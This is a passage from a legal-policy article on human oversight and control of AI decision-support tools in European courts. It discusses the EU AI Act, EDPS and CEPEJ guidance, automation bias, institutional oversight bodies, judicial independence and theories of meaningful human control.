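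A bigger gap concerns the chatbots that judges open in a browser. A system's classification depends on the use its provider intends, and providers of general chatbots do not normally market them for deciding cases. The Dutch court was therefore probably not using a high-risk system in the act's sense when it asked ChatGPT about solar panels. A court that formally adopted such a chatbot for drafting judgments might, however, take on the provider's duties, because Article 25 imposes them on whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The court would then have to meet the design requirements of Article 14 for a product whose inner workings it cannot change. Most American court staff who use AI rely on public platforms, and if European habits are similar, much of what judges do with AI will fall outside the act's oversight rules.

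### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the amended Article 113, the rules on classification, Article 14 and Article 26 apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. (This law is separate from the proposed GDPR amendments.)

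If a system was already on the market or in service before December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation does not settle whether courts are public authorities for this purpose. Annex III calls them judicial authorities, so the point is arguable, but it would be strange to exempt criminal courts from a deadline that binds tax offices.

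European Union lawmakers explain in the regulation's recitals that the grace period covers a type and model of system. A court could buy a drafting program in 2029 and still benefit from the grace period if the provider first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Few AI products stay the same for two years, however. Replacing the underlying language model would surely be a significant change, though the regulation does not mention that case.

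The delay arose because the harmonised standards that providers normally follow to show compliance were not ready. These standards are detailed technical specifications, and a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, reports that by 21 October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. There is still no harmonised standard for human oversight, so a provider designing a court tool today has to work out for itself what "effectively" requires. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26.

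The Digital Omnibus weakened an existing training duty. Since February 2025, providers and deployers of all AI systems had been required to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The stricter duty for judges will be Article 26(2), which will apply only from December 2027 and only to high-risk tools.

### What recital 61 adds

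If the small-claims program issued judgments by itself while a supervisor watched and could halt it, this arrangement might well satisfy the wording of Article 14. The supervisor would understand the program, monitor it and be able to reverse its output, but no human would decide any of the claims.

Recital 61 addresses who decides, which Article 14 does not. It states that AI tools can support the decision-making power of judges but should not replace it, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This principle is closer to involvement and control than to oversight. It would rule out a program that judges alone, however well somebody supervised it.

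A recital has less force than an article, even where it contains the word "must". Recitals give the legislature's reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they do not bind on their own, but that courts use them to interpret the articles. The CJEU was stricter in the Nilsson case in 1998, holding that a recital cannot justify departing from the actual provisions of a law. Automated judging is not among the prohibited AI practices listed in Article 5 of the act, and Recital 61 cannot add it.

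A court can still use the recital to settle doubts about what an article means. The provider of the small-claims program might argue that a power to override each draft is not "appropriate and proportionate" when the claims are worth €50. The court could reply that the final decision must be human-driven whatever the amount, so the judge needs the power every time. The provider might also argue that a program that replaces the judge does not "assist" her and so falls outside point 8(a). That would leave the most intrusive tool subject to the fewest duties, and recital 61 is a strong reason to reject this argument. The Commission seems to agree, because its small-claims example covers "(draft) decisions", which suggests that it includes final decisions as well as drafts.

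Much depends on what "human-driven" means, because a judge who approves 40 drafts in a batch has in some sense driven the process. The recital does not require her to have read the files, and Article 14 gives her the opportunity to check the drafts but does not oblige her to do so.

### Oversight as "active involvement"

In September 2025, the EDPS defined human oversight as the "active involvement" of at least one human operator who monitors a system's operations, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. This defines oversight in terms of involvement, a word EU data protection law uses for something else. The EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation, so the definition does not change what Article 14 means.

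Oversight in the EDPS's sense still requires more than Article 14 does. A supervisor who has a stop button but never looks at the screen is not exercising such oversight, even though the provider may have complied fully with Article 14 by making oversight possible.

The EDPS also distinguishes meaningful oversight from effective oversight. Oversight is meaningful if the human's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, which requires that she be able to monitor the system substantively. It is effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The two overlap, since better decisions are a positive impact. The distinction is still useful because one would assess whether oversight is meaningful by starting with the overseer's time, powers and information, and whether it is effective by comparing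 outcomes with and without her.

The EDPS uses "meaningful" differently from the UK regulator, the ICO. Suppose a judge reads every file, thinks hard about each risk score and overrides a fifth of them, but her overrides are wrong more often than the scores they replace. She is meaningfully involved under the ICO's criteria, which concern her powers and her work on the case, but she fails both of the EDPS's tests because her overrides have made the decisions worse.

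According to the EDPS, where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding by itself and supervise it accordingly. The CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA is similar, but it leads to applying the rules on automated decisions rather than to more supervision.

### Testing for automation bias

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of Article 14's five abilities to enforce. A regulator can inspect a stop button or a manual, but awareness is a state of mind, and the provider only has to enable the overseer to remain aware. A warning against over-reliance above each draft would arguably meet that duty, even if judges soon stopped noticing it.

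Being aware of the bias may not prevent it either. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The experiment did not isolate the effect of awareness, but since experience did not prevent the radiologists' errors, an on-screen warning is unlikely to help a judge much.

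A breach of the act is hard to prove, even with strong evidence of over-reliance. Auditors found that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, but as with judges and risk scores, agreement does not prove reliance. If a judge did adopt a wrong draft out of misplaced trust, the provider could point to its warnings and the court to its training course. Article 14 places no duty on the judge to resist the bias.

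The more promising proposals involve measuring what overseers do. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far people depend on a system, and suggests that operators record their own view before they see the output. If a judge writes down "release" and then orders detention once the score appears, an auditor can see that the score changed her mind, but not whether the new decision was better.

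Planted errors give clearer results, because the tester knows the right response. Airport security software already inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught one. A court could test judges in the small-claims program in a similar way. It might give them 40 closed files with draft judgments, ten of which ignore a payment the debtor has made, and the time they would have on a normal working day. A judge who catches only two of the ten errors is not overseeing the drafts, however much she knows about automation bias.

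Such a test has limits in a court. Judges who know they are being tested will read more carefully than usual, and planting errors in live cases is hard to defend when a missed one could lead to someone losing her home. The test also works best for clear mistakes. It is harder to be sure that a planted risk score is wrong, because once a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have absconded. Testing could also threaten judicial independence, since a justice ministry that ranked judges by their overrides might put more pressure on them than the software does.

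One answer is to publish results for the court as a whole. The EDPS describes Johann Laux's proposal to base oversight on institutionalised distrust, meaning that institutions should plan for bias and mistakes by their overseers. Among other things, organisations would have to share the results of tests of their human oversight. The AI Act does not require this or set a pass mark for such tests. A harmonised standard could do both, which would make Article 14(4)(b) much easier to enforce.

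### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, and countries outside Europe can join. Article 8 requires each state to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks".

The convention does not list the abilities an overseer must have, divide the work between provider and deployer, or even specify that a human must oversee an individual system. The explanatory report uses "oversight" very broadly, to include audits, certification and supervisory authorities. A state could probably comply by having an agency audit its courts' software every year, even if nobody in the courthouse could switch it off, but this would not meet the AI Act's requirements for a high-risk tool.

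The convention reaches further in other respects. It covers public authorities' AI activities throughout a system's life wherever they may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a tool does not have to appear on a list like Annex III. The chronology software that the Commission leaves outside point 8(a) could therefore fall under the convention. Article 5 of the convention also requires states to seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine judicial independence or access to justice. These duties bind governments, however, so a litigant who thinks nobody was watching the program would normally have to rely on national law.

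## Whether the deciding judge can be the overseer

A court that deploys a high-risk tool under the AI Act must name people to oversee the tool. The judge who uses it is the obvious candidate, because she already has to decide what to do with each output in her cases and naming her requires no new staff. The act allows this if she meets the conditions in Article 26.

### The case for the judge

A judge's legal skill is a good reason to choose her as the overseer. *Ethical Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in Judiciary* (2025) points to the contextual knowledge, experience and legal reasoning that judges bring to an AI system's output. If the small-claims program drafts a judgment that applies the wrong limitation period, a judge will probably notice the mistake, which a data scientist would probably miss.

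The judge also has real authority over the outcome. She can discard a draft without anyone's permission, unlike the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

The judge's independence matters most when the state is a party. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial before an independent and impartial tribunal, and *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) lists judicial independence among the rights to consider when assessing AI systems. An official in the justice ministry would be a poor choice to review a risk score in a case the state is prosecuting.

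Finally, a judge has to give reasons so that the parties and a higher court can check them. Carnat, in *Automation as Delegation of Power*, counts this duty among the constitutional constraints on AI in the courts. Carnat also cites a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who made an initial decision, had a language model generate reasoning for it and then revised the text. An appeal court that reads such a judgment sees arguments for the outcome, but they may not be the ones that persuaded the judge.

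These strengths all concern the case in front of the judge. idw, a German science news service, offers a comparison with driverless taxis. Nobody in the car makes decisions, and trained staff in a control centre watch several vehicles at once and intervene when something goes wrong. A judge with a drafting program is more like a driver with a navigation system, who decides where her own car goes but cannot see whether the same system is sending other cars into danger.

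### Banks on judges in the loop

*Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) considers judges who review each AI output and decide whether to override, disregard or defer to it. Banks assesses the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to this work, and finds that overseeing a high-risk decision support system is too big a task for them alone. Evidence from elsewhere helps show how each of these factors could cause problems.

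A judge is responsible to the parties before her and must decide on the evidence and arguments they have put forward. An overseer has to compare the program's drafts across other people's cases, but a judge who relied on such a comparison would be using material that neither party had seen. An overseer must also sometimes stop the program and let everyone wait, which conflicts with the judge's duty to give her parties a prompt ruling.

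The deciding judge can check a draft against the law because she is trained in it, but a risk score is harder for her to check. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is more difficult than making a prediction oneself. Governments ask people to check these predictions even though they adopt the tools for predicting better than people do.

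The judge may have an incentive to follow the tool. If she releases a defendant despite a high score and he absconds, she will have to answer for it, whereas if she detains him, she can point to the score. National Magazine's *Keeping humans in the loop* imagines a similar situation, in which a sentence causes a public outcry and the judge has to explain why she did not follow the machine's recommendation.

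Judges face few formal consequences for errors they make by trusting an AI tool too much, whereas lawyers face sanctions for such errors. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes.

Bias is the hardest of the four for a judge to notice in herself. Besides automation bias, researchers have described selective adherence, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it fits one's existing beliefs about a group of people and to reject it otherwise. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* credits Alon-Barkat and Busuioc with the first paper on both biases in public administration. A judge with this habit may override the tool often and so look like an attentive overseer. Each override may seem reasonable by itself, and the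 problem appears only when someone compares many of them.

Careful judges will also differ from one another. *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, a doctoral project plan from AlgoSoc, the Dutch research consortium that lists Banks's article among its publications, warns that judges may use their discretion over the same system differently. Litigants would then be treated unequally, and the court would lose the consistency that was one of its reasons for buying the system. No single judge can correct this, because she does not know how her colleagues use it.

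Banks's alternative still involves judges, but in a different way, and does not leave oversight to technicians. She argues that it would meet the AI Act's requirements and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Four years before Banks, Green made a broader case against relying on the person who uses the tool. He surveyed 41 policies worldwide on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. He uses "human oversight" to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. This is closer to what data protection law calls human involvement than to the system-wide monitoring in Article 14.

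Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. According to most of the research he reviews, people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and explanations and training do not solve the problem.

The second flaw is that the policies make poor tools easier to adopt and shift the blame for mistakes to whoever used the tool. Green's example is a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A court that names each judge as the overseer of a program she did not choose could end up blaming her in the same way. The EDPS has since advised organisations not to misuse human oversight as a fall-back responsibility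 when systems fail.

The evidence for the first flaw is now less one-sided. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where staff decided which reports of possible harm to investigate. Staff who had an algorithm's help made decisions that were more equal across race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than those of staff alone and, by the researchers' estimates, than those the algorithm would have made by itself. Screening reports is very different from adjudication, and equality is only one measure of a good decision. Still, the experiment shows that people can improve on an algorithm in some settings, which makes it hard to assume that judges will fail.

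That uncertainty supports Green's remedy, because he wants agencies to find out before they adopt a tool. The remedy, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages.

In the first stage, an agency must explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. It has to consider whether the use crosses a red line, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must present evidence that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests gathering this evidence through experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The agency must also plan how to monitor people's use of the algorithm after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

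In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

In courts, the first stage would separate tools that the AI Act puts in the same class. A decision on pretrial release needs a lot of discretion, so Green would leave it entirely to judges if the risk tool was untrustworthy, and would let a trustworthy tool contribute only as far as rigorous research showed a benefit. A claim for a fixed fee on an undisputed invoice needs hardly any discretion, so Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide it largely or entirely by itself. This conflicts with recital 61 of the AI Act, which calls for the final decision to be human-driven.

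Lawmakers have adopted only part of the idea. Under the AI Act, public bodies must assess how most high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them, and the assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. This duty resembles Green's written justification, but a court does not have to prove that its judges can catch the tool's mistakes, and nobody outside the court has to approve the plan. Carnat draws on the duty in an accountability framework for judicial AI.

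Researchers have taken up his demand for evidence. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective.

### A dedicated body for courts

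*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, questions whether judges have the capacities that the AI Act expects of overseers. It argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, since they may lack full control over the systems. It proposes institutional oversight in the courts, through dedicated bodies that combine human design with human review.

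In the small-claims court, design would include the choices people make before the first draft appears, such as which claims the program may handle and whether the judge sees the evidence before the draft. Review would cover the drafts and what judges did with them. It makes practical sense to give one body both jobs, because reviewers often find problems that only a design change can solve. If judges keep missing part-payments, for example, showing the payment record beside the draft will probably help more than another training day.

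A new body does not guarantee good oversight. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) warns that an institution can fail to oversee even a well-designed, fully interpretable system if its structure does not suit the task. For example, a committee that meets four times a year would struggle to oversee a program that the vendor updates every month.

### When monitoring becomes pressure

Judicial independence is the most serious objection to this approach. In other public services, supervising overrides is ordinary management. Green mentions agencies, including the child welfare service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that require written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Applied to judges, that rule would let a court president decide whether a defendant goes home. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Parlov-Tkalčić v. Croatia* (2009) that judges must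 be free from pressure from inside the judiciary, including from court presidents, as well as from outside it.

Monitoring can influence judges even if nobody has a veto. Suppose the court administration circulates a monthly table showing that one judge overrides 30 per cent of risk scores and her colleagues about 5 per cent. Her rate may be higher simply because she hears the unusual cases, and nobody tells her to change it. But if the person who compiles the table also has a say in her promotion, she will probably think about the table the next time she considers overriding a score.

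The vendor would like judges to agree with its product, because a high override rate looks bad when the contract comes up for renewal. It also writes the instructions that the court must follow. Some concern the tool's limits, such as an instruction not to use the score for defendants under 18 because the developers never tested it on them. But an instruction to depart from the score only in exceptional circumstances is a company's rule about who goes to jail. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether a judge could obey the instruction and still reach any outcome that the law allows.

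The objection is therefore strong against monitoring judges but weak against monitoring the system. Independence protects a judge's freedom to decide cases, but it doesn't give her a right to use a program that miscounts payments. It can even be a reason to monitor the system. If a vendor lowers the threshold for a "high" score in a routine update, judges across the country may start detaining more people although none of them chose to, so somebody outside the vendor has to be able to notice the change.

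### Separating the tasks

To keep oversight from becoming pressure on judges, a court has to control who gets information about individual judges and how they can use it. The deciding judge alone should have power over the output in her own case. She should be able to reject it as easily as accept it, without filling in a form or getting anyone's approval. If she thinks the output is wrong, she can report it as a fault in the program.

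An oversight body would study outputs, rulings and fault reports with the judges' names removed. Judges chosen by the judiciary could sit on it alongside statisticians and software specialists. The body could require the court's leadership to have the program corrected or suspended, but it could not comment on a pending case. Any suspension should apply to every judge or to a whole class of cases, because taking the program away from one judge who often overrides it would look like a punishment.

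The vendor needs the fault reports and some test files to repair its product, but not override rates for individual judges. The people who promote, assign or discipline judges don't need those rates either, so they should have no access to the data.

Removing names does not always hide who a judge is. If a court has only one family judge, people can tell whose rulings the family data describe. A regional or national body could pool data from several courts, which would also make its statistics more reliable.

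If judges in a region override the tool more often in favour of white defendants, pooled data can reveal the disparity but not which judges are responsible. The body could send each judge her own figures in confidence, but if she ignored them, the parties would have only the usual appeals and complaints. Some biased decisions would probably survive under this arrangement. That seems less dangerous than giving court presidents a ranking of judges by how often they follow the tool, because the ranking could influence every judge's decisions.

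Green's public approval stage would also need adjustment for courts. An elected body can debate a risk tool before anyone uses it without interfering in individual cases, but if it could also withdraw the tool whenever judges released too many people, that power would put pressure on the judges. A judicial council could decide on the tool instead, after publishing the court's justification and inviting comments.

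### One case and many cases

Even a judge with plenty of time and good statistical training could not do all of this work, because one judge sees too few cases. Suppose that 40 per cent of older defendants with a score of eight abscond if released, but only 20 per cent of those under 25. The score then overstates the risk that young defendants will abscond. A judge who releases ten young defendants with that score in a year can expect two to abscond. If the score were accurate for them, she could expect four, but she would still see two or fewer in about one year in six by chance. She therefore cannot reliably tell from a year's cases whether the score is wrong.

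Forty such judges would release 400 young defendants in total. About 80 would abscond instead of 160, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But someone has to record what happened to the defendants and combine the results, and even then the figures provide no direct evidence about the people whom judges detained.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reviewing aggregate performance works at scale but is slow to reveal harm to individuals. If a defendant's score is wrong because he missed a hearing while in hospital, someone needs to notice the error before the ruling, and only the judge is in a position to do so.

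*Humans in the Loop* (2023) distinguishes several ways a human can correct a system, including correcting errors, adjusting to the situation and correcting bias. The following division of work adds the remaining oversight tasks.

| Task | What the judge can do in one case | What needs a view across cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Notice that a draft leaves out a payment | Find out how often this happens and in which kinds of claim |
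| Adjusting to the situation | Discount a missed hearing because the defendant was in hospital | Discover that the program treats all missed hearings alike |
| Correcting bias | Question a score that seems to depend on the defendant's address | Compare what happens to different groups with the same score |
| Limiting over-reliance | Form her own view before she opens the output | Test whether judges catch planted errors in closed files |
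| Overriding | Reject the output and decide otherwise | Nothing, since this belongs to the judge alone |
| Stopping the system | Decline to use it in this case | Suspend it for the whole court and reassign the waiting cases |

The two kinds of work depend on each other. The oversight body will often first learn of a problem from a judge's fault report, and a judge can question a score more sensibly if the body has told her that the program scores young people too high. Judges who use the program can also serve on the body, as long as they do not review data from their own cases.

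Under Article 26, a court can assign the tasks within a case to its judges and the rest to the members of an oversight body, and give each group the training and authority its work requires.

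## Human control: who has power over the tool and the outcome

A court can assign all these oversight tasks without settling questions of control, such as who chooses the program, who sets the threshold for a high score, and whether a judge may decide a case without using the program. Data protection law has a test for human involvement, and the AI Act lists the abilities that overseers need, but neither has a comparable provision on human control in courts. The fullest accounts of human control come from philosophy, non-binding guidance for courts and a debate about weapons.

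### The origin in the weapons debate

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have debated such weapons at the UN since 2014. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, argued that every individual attack should be under "meaningful human control". Humans rather than computers would then control decisions to use lethal force and be morally responsible for them.

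Many governments liked the principle of meaningful human control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Without one, lawmakers could not derive rules from the principle and engineers could not design for it.

A person can be in the loop without having control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, since the weapon cannot fire without him, but he has too little information and too few options to control the attack. Even a person with real influence may lack control if she misunderstands what the system can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming someone who lacked them would be unfair and hard to defend in court.

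The term has since spread well beyond weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the purpose of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations where no moral agent is responsible. Because a judge signs every judgment, courts are less likely to face such a gap than to have a judge who is formally responsible for something she did not control.

### Tracking and tracing

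Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people and machines acting together and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

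The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, people and software together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts. If those reasons or facts had been different, the outcome should have changed to match. Good results alone do not show that a system meets this condition. In one experiment, a program reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

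The *tracing* condition is met when the outcome can be traced to at least one person who designed or used the system and who properly understands what it does and its moral significance. That person need not be the last to act. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because they earlier decided to drink and drive. If a pilot cannot prevent a collision because of a design fault, the designers may be responsible.

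Neither condition requires a human to make the final decision. The system can track the reasons of a legislator or a programmer. A fully automated small-claims program could therefore be under meaningful human control if it faithfully applied parliament's rules and its designers understood it. Recital 61 of the AI Act would still count against it. Human control also does not guarantee justice, because a program can faithfully carry out a cruel detention policy.

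### Applying the conditions to a score and a draft

Suppose a judge may detain a defendant before trial only if he is likely to flee. Two defendants have each missed a hearing, one because he had left town and the other because he was in hospital. The program records both as missed hearings and gives both a score of eight, so the program alone does not track the reason that matters. If the judge reads the files and releases the man who was in hospital, she and the program together do track it. If she detains nearly everyone with an eight, they do not track it, even though some of those defendants would have fled.

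The reasons can also change. If parliament limits pretrial detention to violent offences, somebody must be able to change how the court uses the score. Otherwise, judges may keep applying a policy that the legislature has abandoned.

Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent at their own job. The judge knows what a month in jail does to a defendant but may not know how the program arrived at a score of eight. The vendor's engineers know how it calculates scores but may never have seen a bail hearing. If nobody understands enough of both, the judge's signature does not satisfy the tracing condition.

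Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. A vendor that refuses to explain its system's score fails in the designers' duty. A judge who knows this and relies on the score anyway is partly responsible for the outcome.

A machine draft raises different problems depending on when the judge makes up her mind. If she decides the case first and gives the program her conclusion and reasons, the draft should change when her view of the evidence does. If the program drafts from the file and she only skims the result, the judgment may follow patterns in old cases. Adding new evidence, such as a receipt, to the file of a closed case and repeating the process would show whether the judgment she signs responds to the evidence.

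A judge who signs 40 drafts unread may be unable to explain later why a particular debtor lost. Her responsibility traces back to her decision to sign without reading, much as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink. If the court president set a quota that made reading impossible, some of the responsibility traces back to the president. But the president may not understand the program either, so it is possible that people are to blame but nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

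### User control in the CEPEJ's charter

The CEPEJ adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018. It was the first European text to set out ethical principles for this use of AI, according to the Council of Europe. The last of its five principles, "under user control", rules out a "prescriptive approach" and aims to ensure that users are informed and in control of their choices.

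The CEPEJ later turned the principles into 29 questions in its *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023). The questionnaire is for officials who buy court software or manage its development, rather than for judges. The CEPEJ lists "forced use of AI" among the risks to user control. This can happen when users have no way to opt out or cannot easily find it.

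Yet the five questions under that principle cover whether users know that they are using AI, whether it may mislead them, and what documentation and training they receive; none concerns a right to refuse the tool. A question about human alternatives and opting out appears under fundamental rights, but it does not apply to tools for triage and case allocation, so officials left it blank when completing a copy for GIADA 2, an Italian tool of that kind. They also answered that users received no clear indication that they were using AI, although the CEPEJ says a court should provide one before deployment.

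The CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) go much further. They say that judges should be able to opt out of receiving AI suggestions. The output must never bind judges, its use must not be mandatory, and judges must not have to give specific reasons for departing from it. The guidelines also advise against designing models to be as persuasive as possible. This matters because a judge who is legally free to disagree with a fluent draft can still find it hard to resist.

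The CEPEJ recommends that judges should not have to activate the system themselves, because procedural law should determine its use in advance. This is in some tension with the right to opt out. A court could reconcile the two by running the tool automatically and letting each judge switch it off before the first suggestion appears, since she cannot forget a suggestion she has already read.

The CJEU's AI policy for its own work requires "appropriate human oversight" when AI and humans share tasks. In judicial procedures, however, its judges and Advocates General, who advise the court on cases, must "remain in full control". The court thus uses the stronger term for the work closest to its judgments.

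### Lessons from weapons and surgical robots

In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) make the principle of user control more specific. They read it as ruling out AI decisions that are binding and final but allowing some automation. From the weapons debate, they derive three functions for the human in a court. The human must act as a fail-safe against errors of law and fact, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's freedom, welfare and property.

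Surgical robots show why the right amount of control varies. ROBODOC mills bone, while STAR, an experimental robot, has stitched pigs' intestines. Both carry out a task under a surgeon's supervision, but the surgeon has to watch STAR more closely because soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow, while bone is rigid. Similarly, an undisputed invoice and a custody dispute may need different levels of control even if a court uses the same software for both.

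Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose rules that would assign each use to one of four levels, taking into account what the program does, the area of law, and how the program processes information.

| Level | Division of work | Where they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human does the work with a program's support | In general, if users have training and adequate information and machine bias does not affect their judgment |
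| L1 | The program suggests a course of action and a human approves or rejects it, but must justify departures | Routine tasks and, at most, decisions on fundamental rights |
| L2 | The program issues a binding decision, which a human checks only if a party asks | Routine tasks, but not decisions on fundamental rights |
| L3 | The program's decision is binding and final | Only for rights that the parties may give up, with the informed consent of everyone concerned |

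They treat unpredictable software, such as deep learning, as a strong reason to require L0. Many current tools rely on deep learning, so this would limit much of the AI used in courts to a support role.

L1 is the weak point of the scheme because it requires judges to give reasons only when they depart from the program's recommendation, which pushes them to follow it. The CEPEJ's guidelines reject such a requirement for generative AI. They do not cover ordinary risk scores, but the requirement puts the same pressure on judges there. The scheme would be better with a separate level for recommendations that a judge may reject without explanation.

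Amoroso and Tamburrini also count the admissibility of evidence among the routine activities suitable for L1 or L2. That may be right when a document is missing a stamp, but a ruling on whether to admit a confession can decide a criminal trial.

### Three objects of control

In a court, control can mean power over the outcome of a case, over whether to use a tool in that case, or over whether the judiciary adopts the tool at all. The same person need not hold all three.

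Suppose a justice ministry buys a risk-scoring program and has the score printed on the first page of every bail file. The judge controls the outcome, because she may release any defendant without giving special reasons. But she has no control over the program's use, because she cannot decide the case without seeing the score, or over its adoption, because nobody consulted her or her colleagues before the purchase.

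The tool can also weaken the judge's control of the outcome, even though her legal powers stay the same. She reads the file with the tool's score already in mind, and the tool's designers have decided what counts as a missed hearing and how much it matters. She can reject their choices in a particular case only if she knows what they were.

The judiciary as an institution can also lack control over the tools judges use. A judge who opens ChatGPT in a browser decides for herself whether to use it and what to do with the answer, but the judiciary may never have decided to adopt it. If her court then bans public chatbots, the judiciary gains control over adoption, but she loses some control over use. That trade-off may well be sensible, because an individual judge is poorly placed to check a vendor's security or negotiate a contract.

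A court that formally adopts an AI tool may still have little power over it. In October 2025, the CEPEJ surveyed its network of national representatives and received 33 responses. Forty-six per cent confirmed that their courts used generative AI, and 74 per cent of those mentioned standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT. A court can stop using such a product, but it has little influence over how the next version works. The CEPEJ recommends running judicial systems on infrastructure under public control, or in collaboration with the supplier if the model is commercial. It also recommends pilot projects that a court can reverse.

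It matters whether the judiciary or the government chooses the tool. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) draws on Kenneth Laudon's 1974 study of computers in American public administration. In that study, projects tended to focus on saving money, central control and monitoring employees when an outside authority set the objectives, but on the quality of the organisation's work when the organisation set its own. The study is old and did not concern judges, but a ministry that wants shorter queues could easily choose a different drafting tool than judges would.

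Political calls in 2026 to keep humans in control of AI concern AI in general, not who writes judgments. A government could keep the power to shut down every dangerous AI system in the country while its judges signed AI-drafted judgments without reading them.

### Koulu's criticism of EU policy

Koulu argues that EU policymakers promised more control over complex systems than people can deliver. Human oversight appeals to lawmakers because it fits existing procedures and is easy to prove afterwards. A log can show that someone approved a decision, even if she did not understand it. Oversight may then become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

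Much of the decision-making moves from the judge to the people who design the system and set its parameters in advance. Giving her a more prominent approval button does not return those choices to her. It may even hide her loss of control, because the procedure still appears to have a human decision-maker at its centre.

Koulu wrote before the AI Act, which addresses part of the criticism because Article 26 requires more than a button. But a court could meet all of that article's requirements without giving its judges any say in the design.

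Koulu also warns against comparing automation with an imaginary past in which officials decided everything freely. Courts already use standard solutions for many routine cases. A drafting program takes little discretion from a judge who has always issued the same order for an unpaid invoice. It takes away much more when the facts are unusual but the program still steers her towards the standard order.

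### A formal account of the human in the loop

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory to describe how much a human can affect a result. It models the program as a machine that sometimes consults an "oracle", which here is the human. The oracle supplies answers that the program does not work out for itself, and those answers may be wrong.

What matters is whether the program makes a *real query*, meaning that different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the program does not count. This gives three main classes, which one can illustrate with the small-claims program:

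- **Trivial monitoring.** The program makes no real queries. It prepares one judgment, and the judge can only let it through or stop it. If *x* is the case file and *t* is the program's calculation, the result is *t*(*x*), whoever the judge is.
- **Endpoint action.** The program makes one real query, and the answer is the result. It might offer the judge three possible awards and issue the one she chooses. The result is *f*(*t*(*x*)), where *f* stands for the judge's response to what the program shows her.
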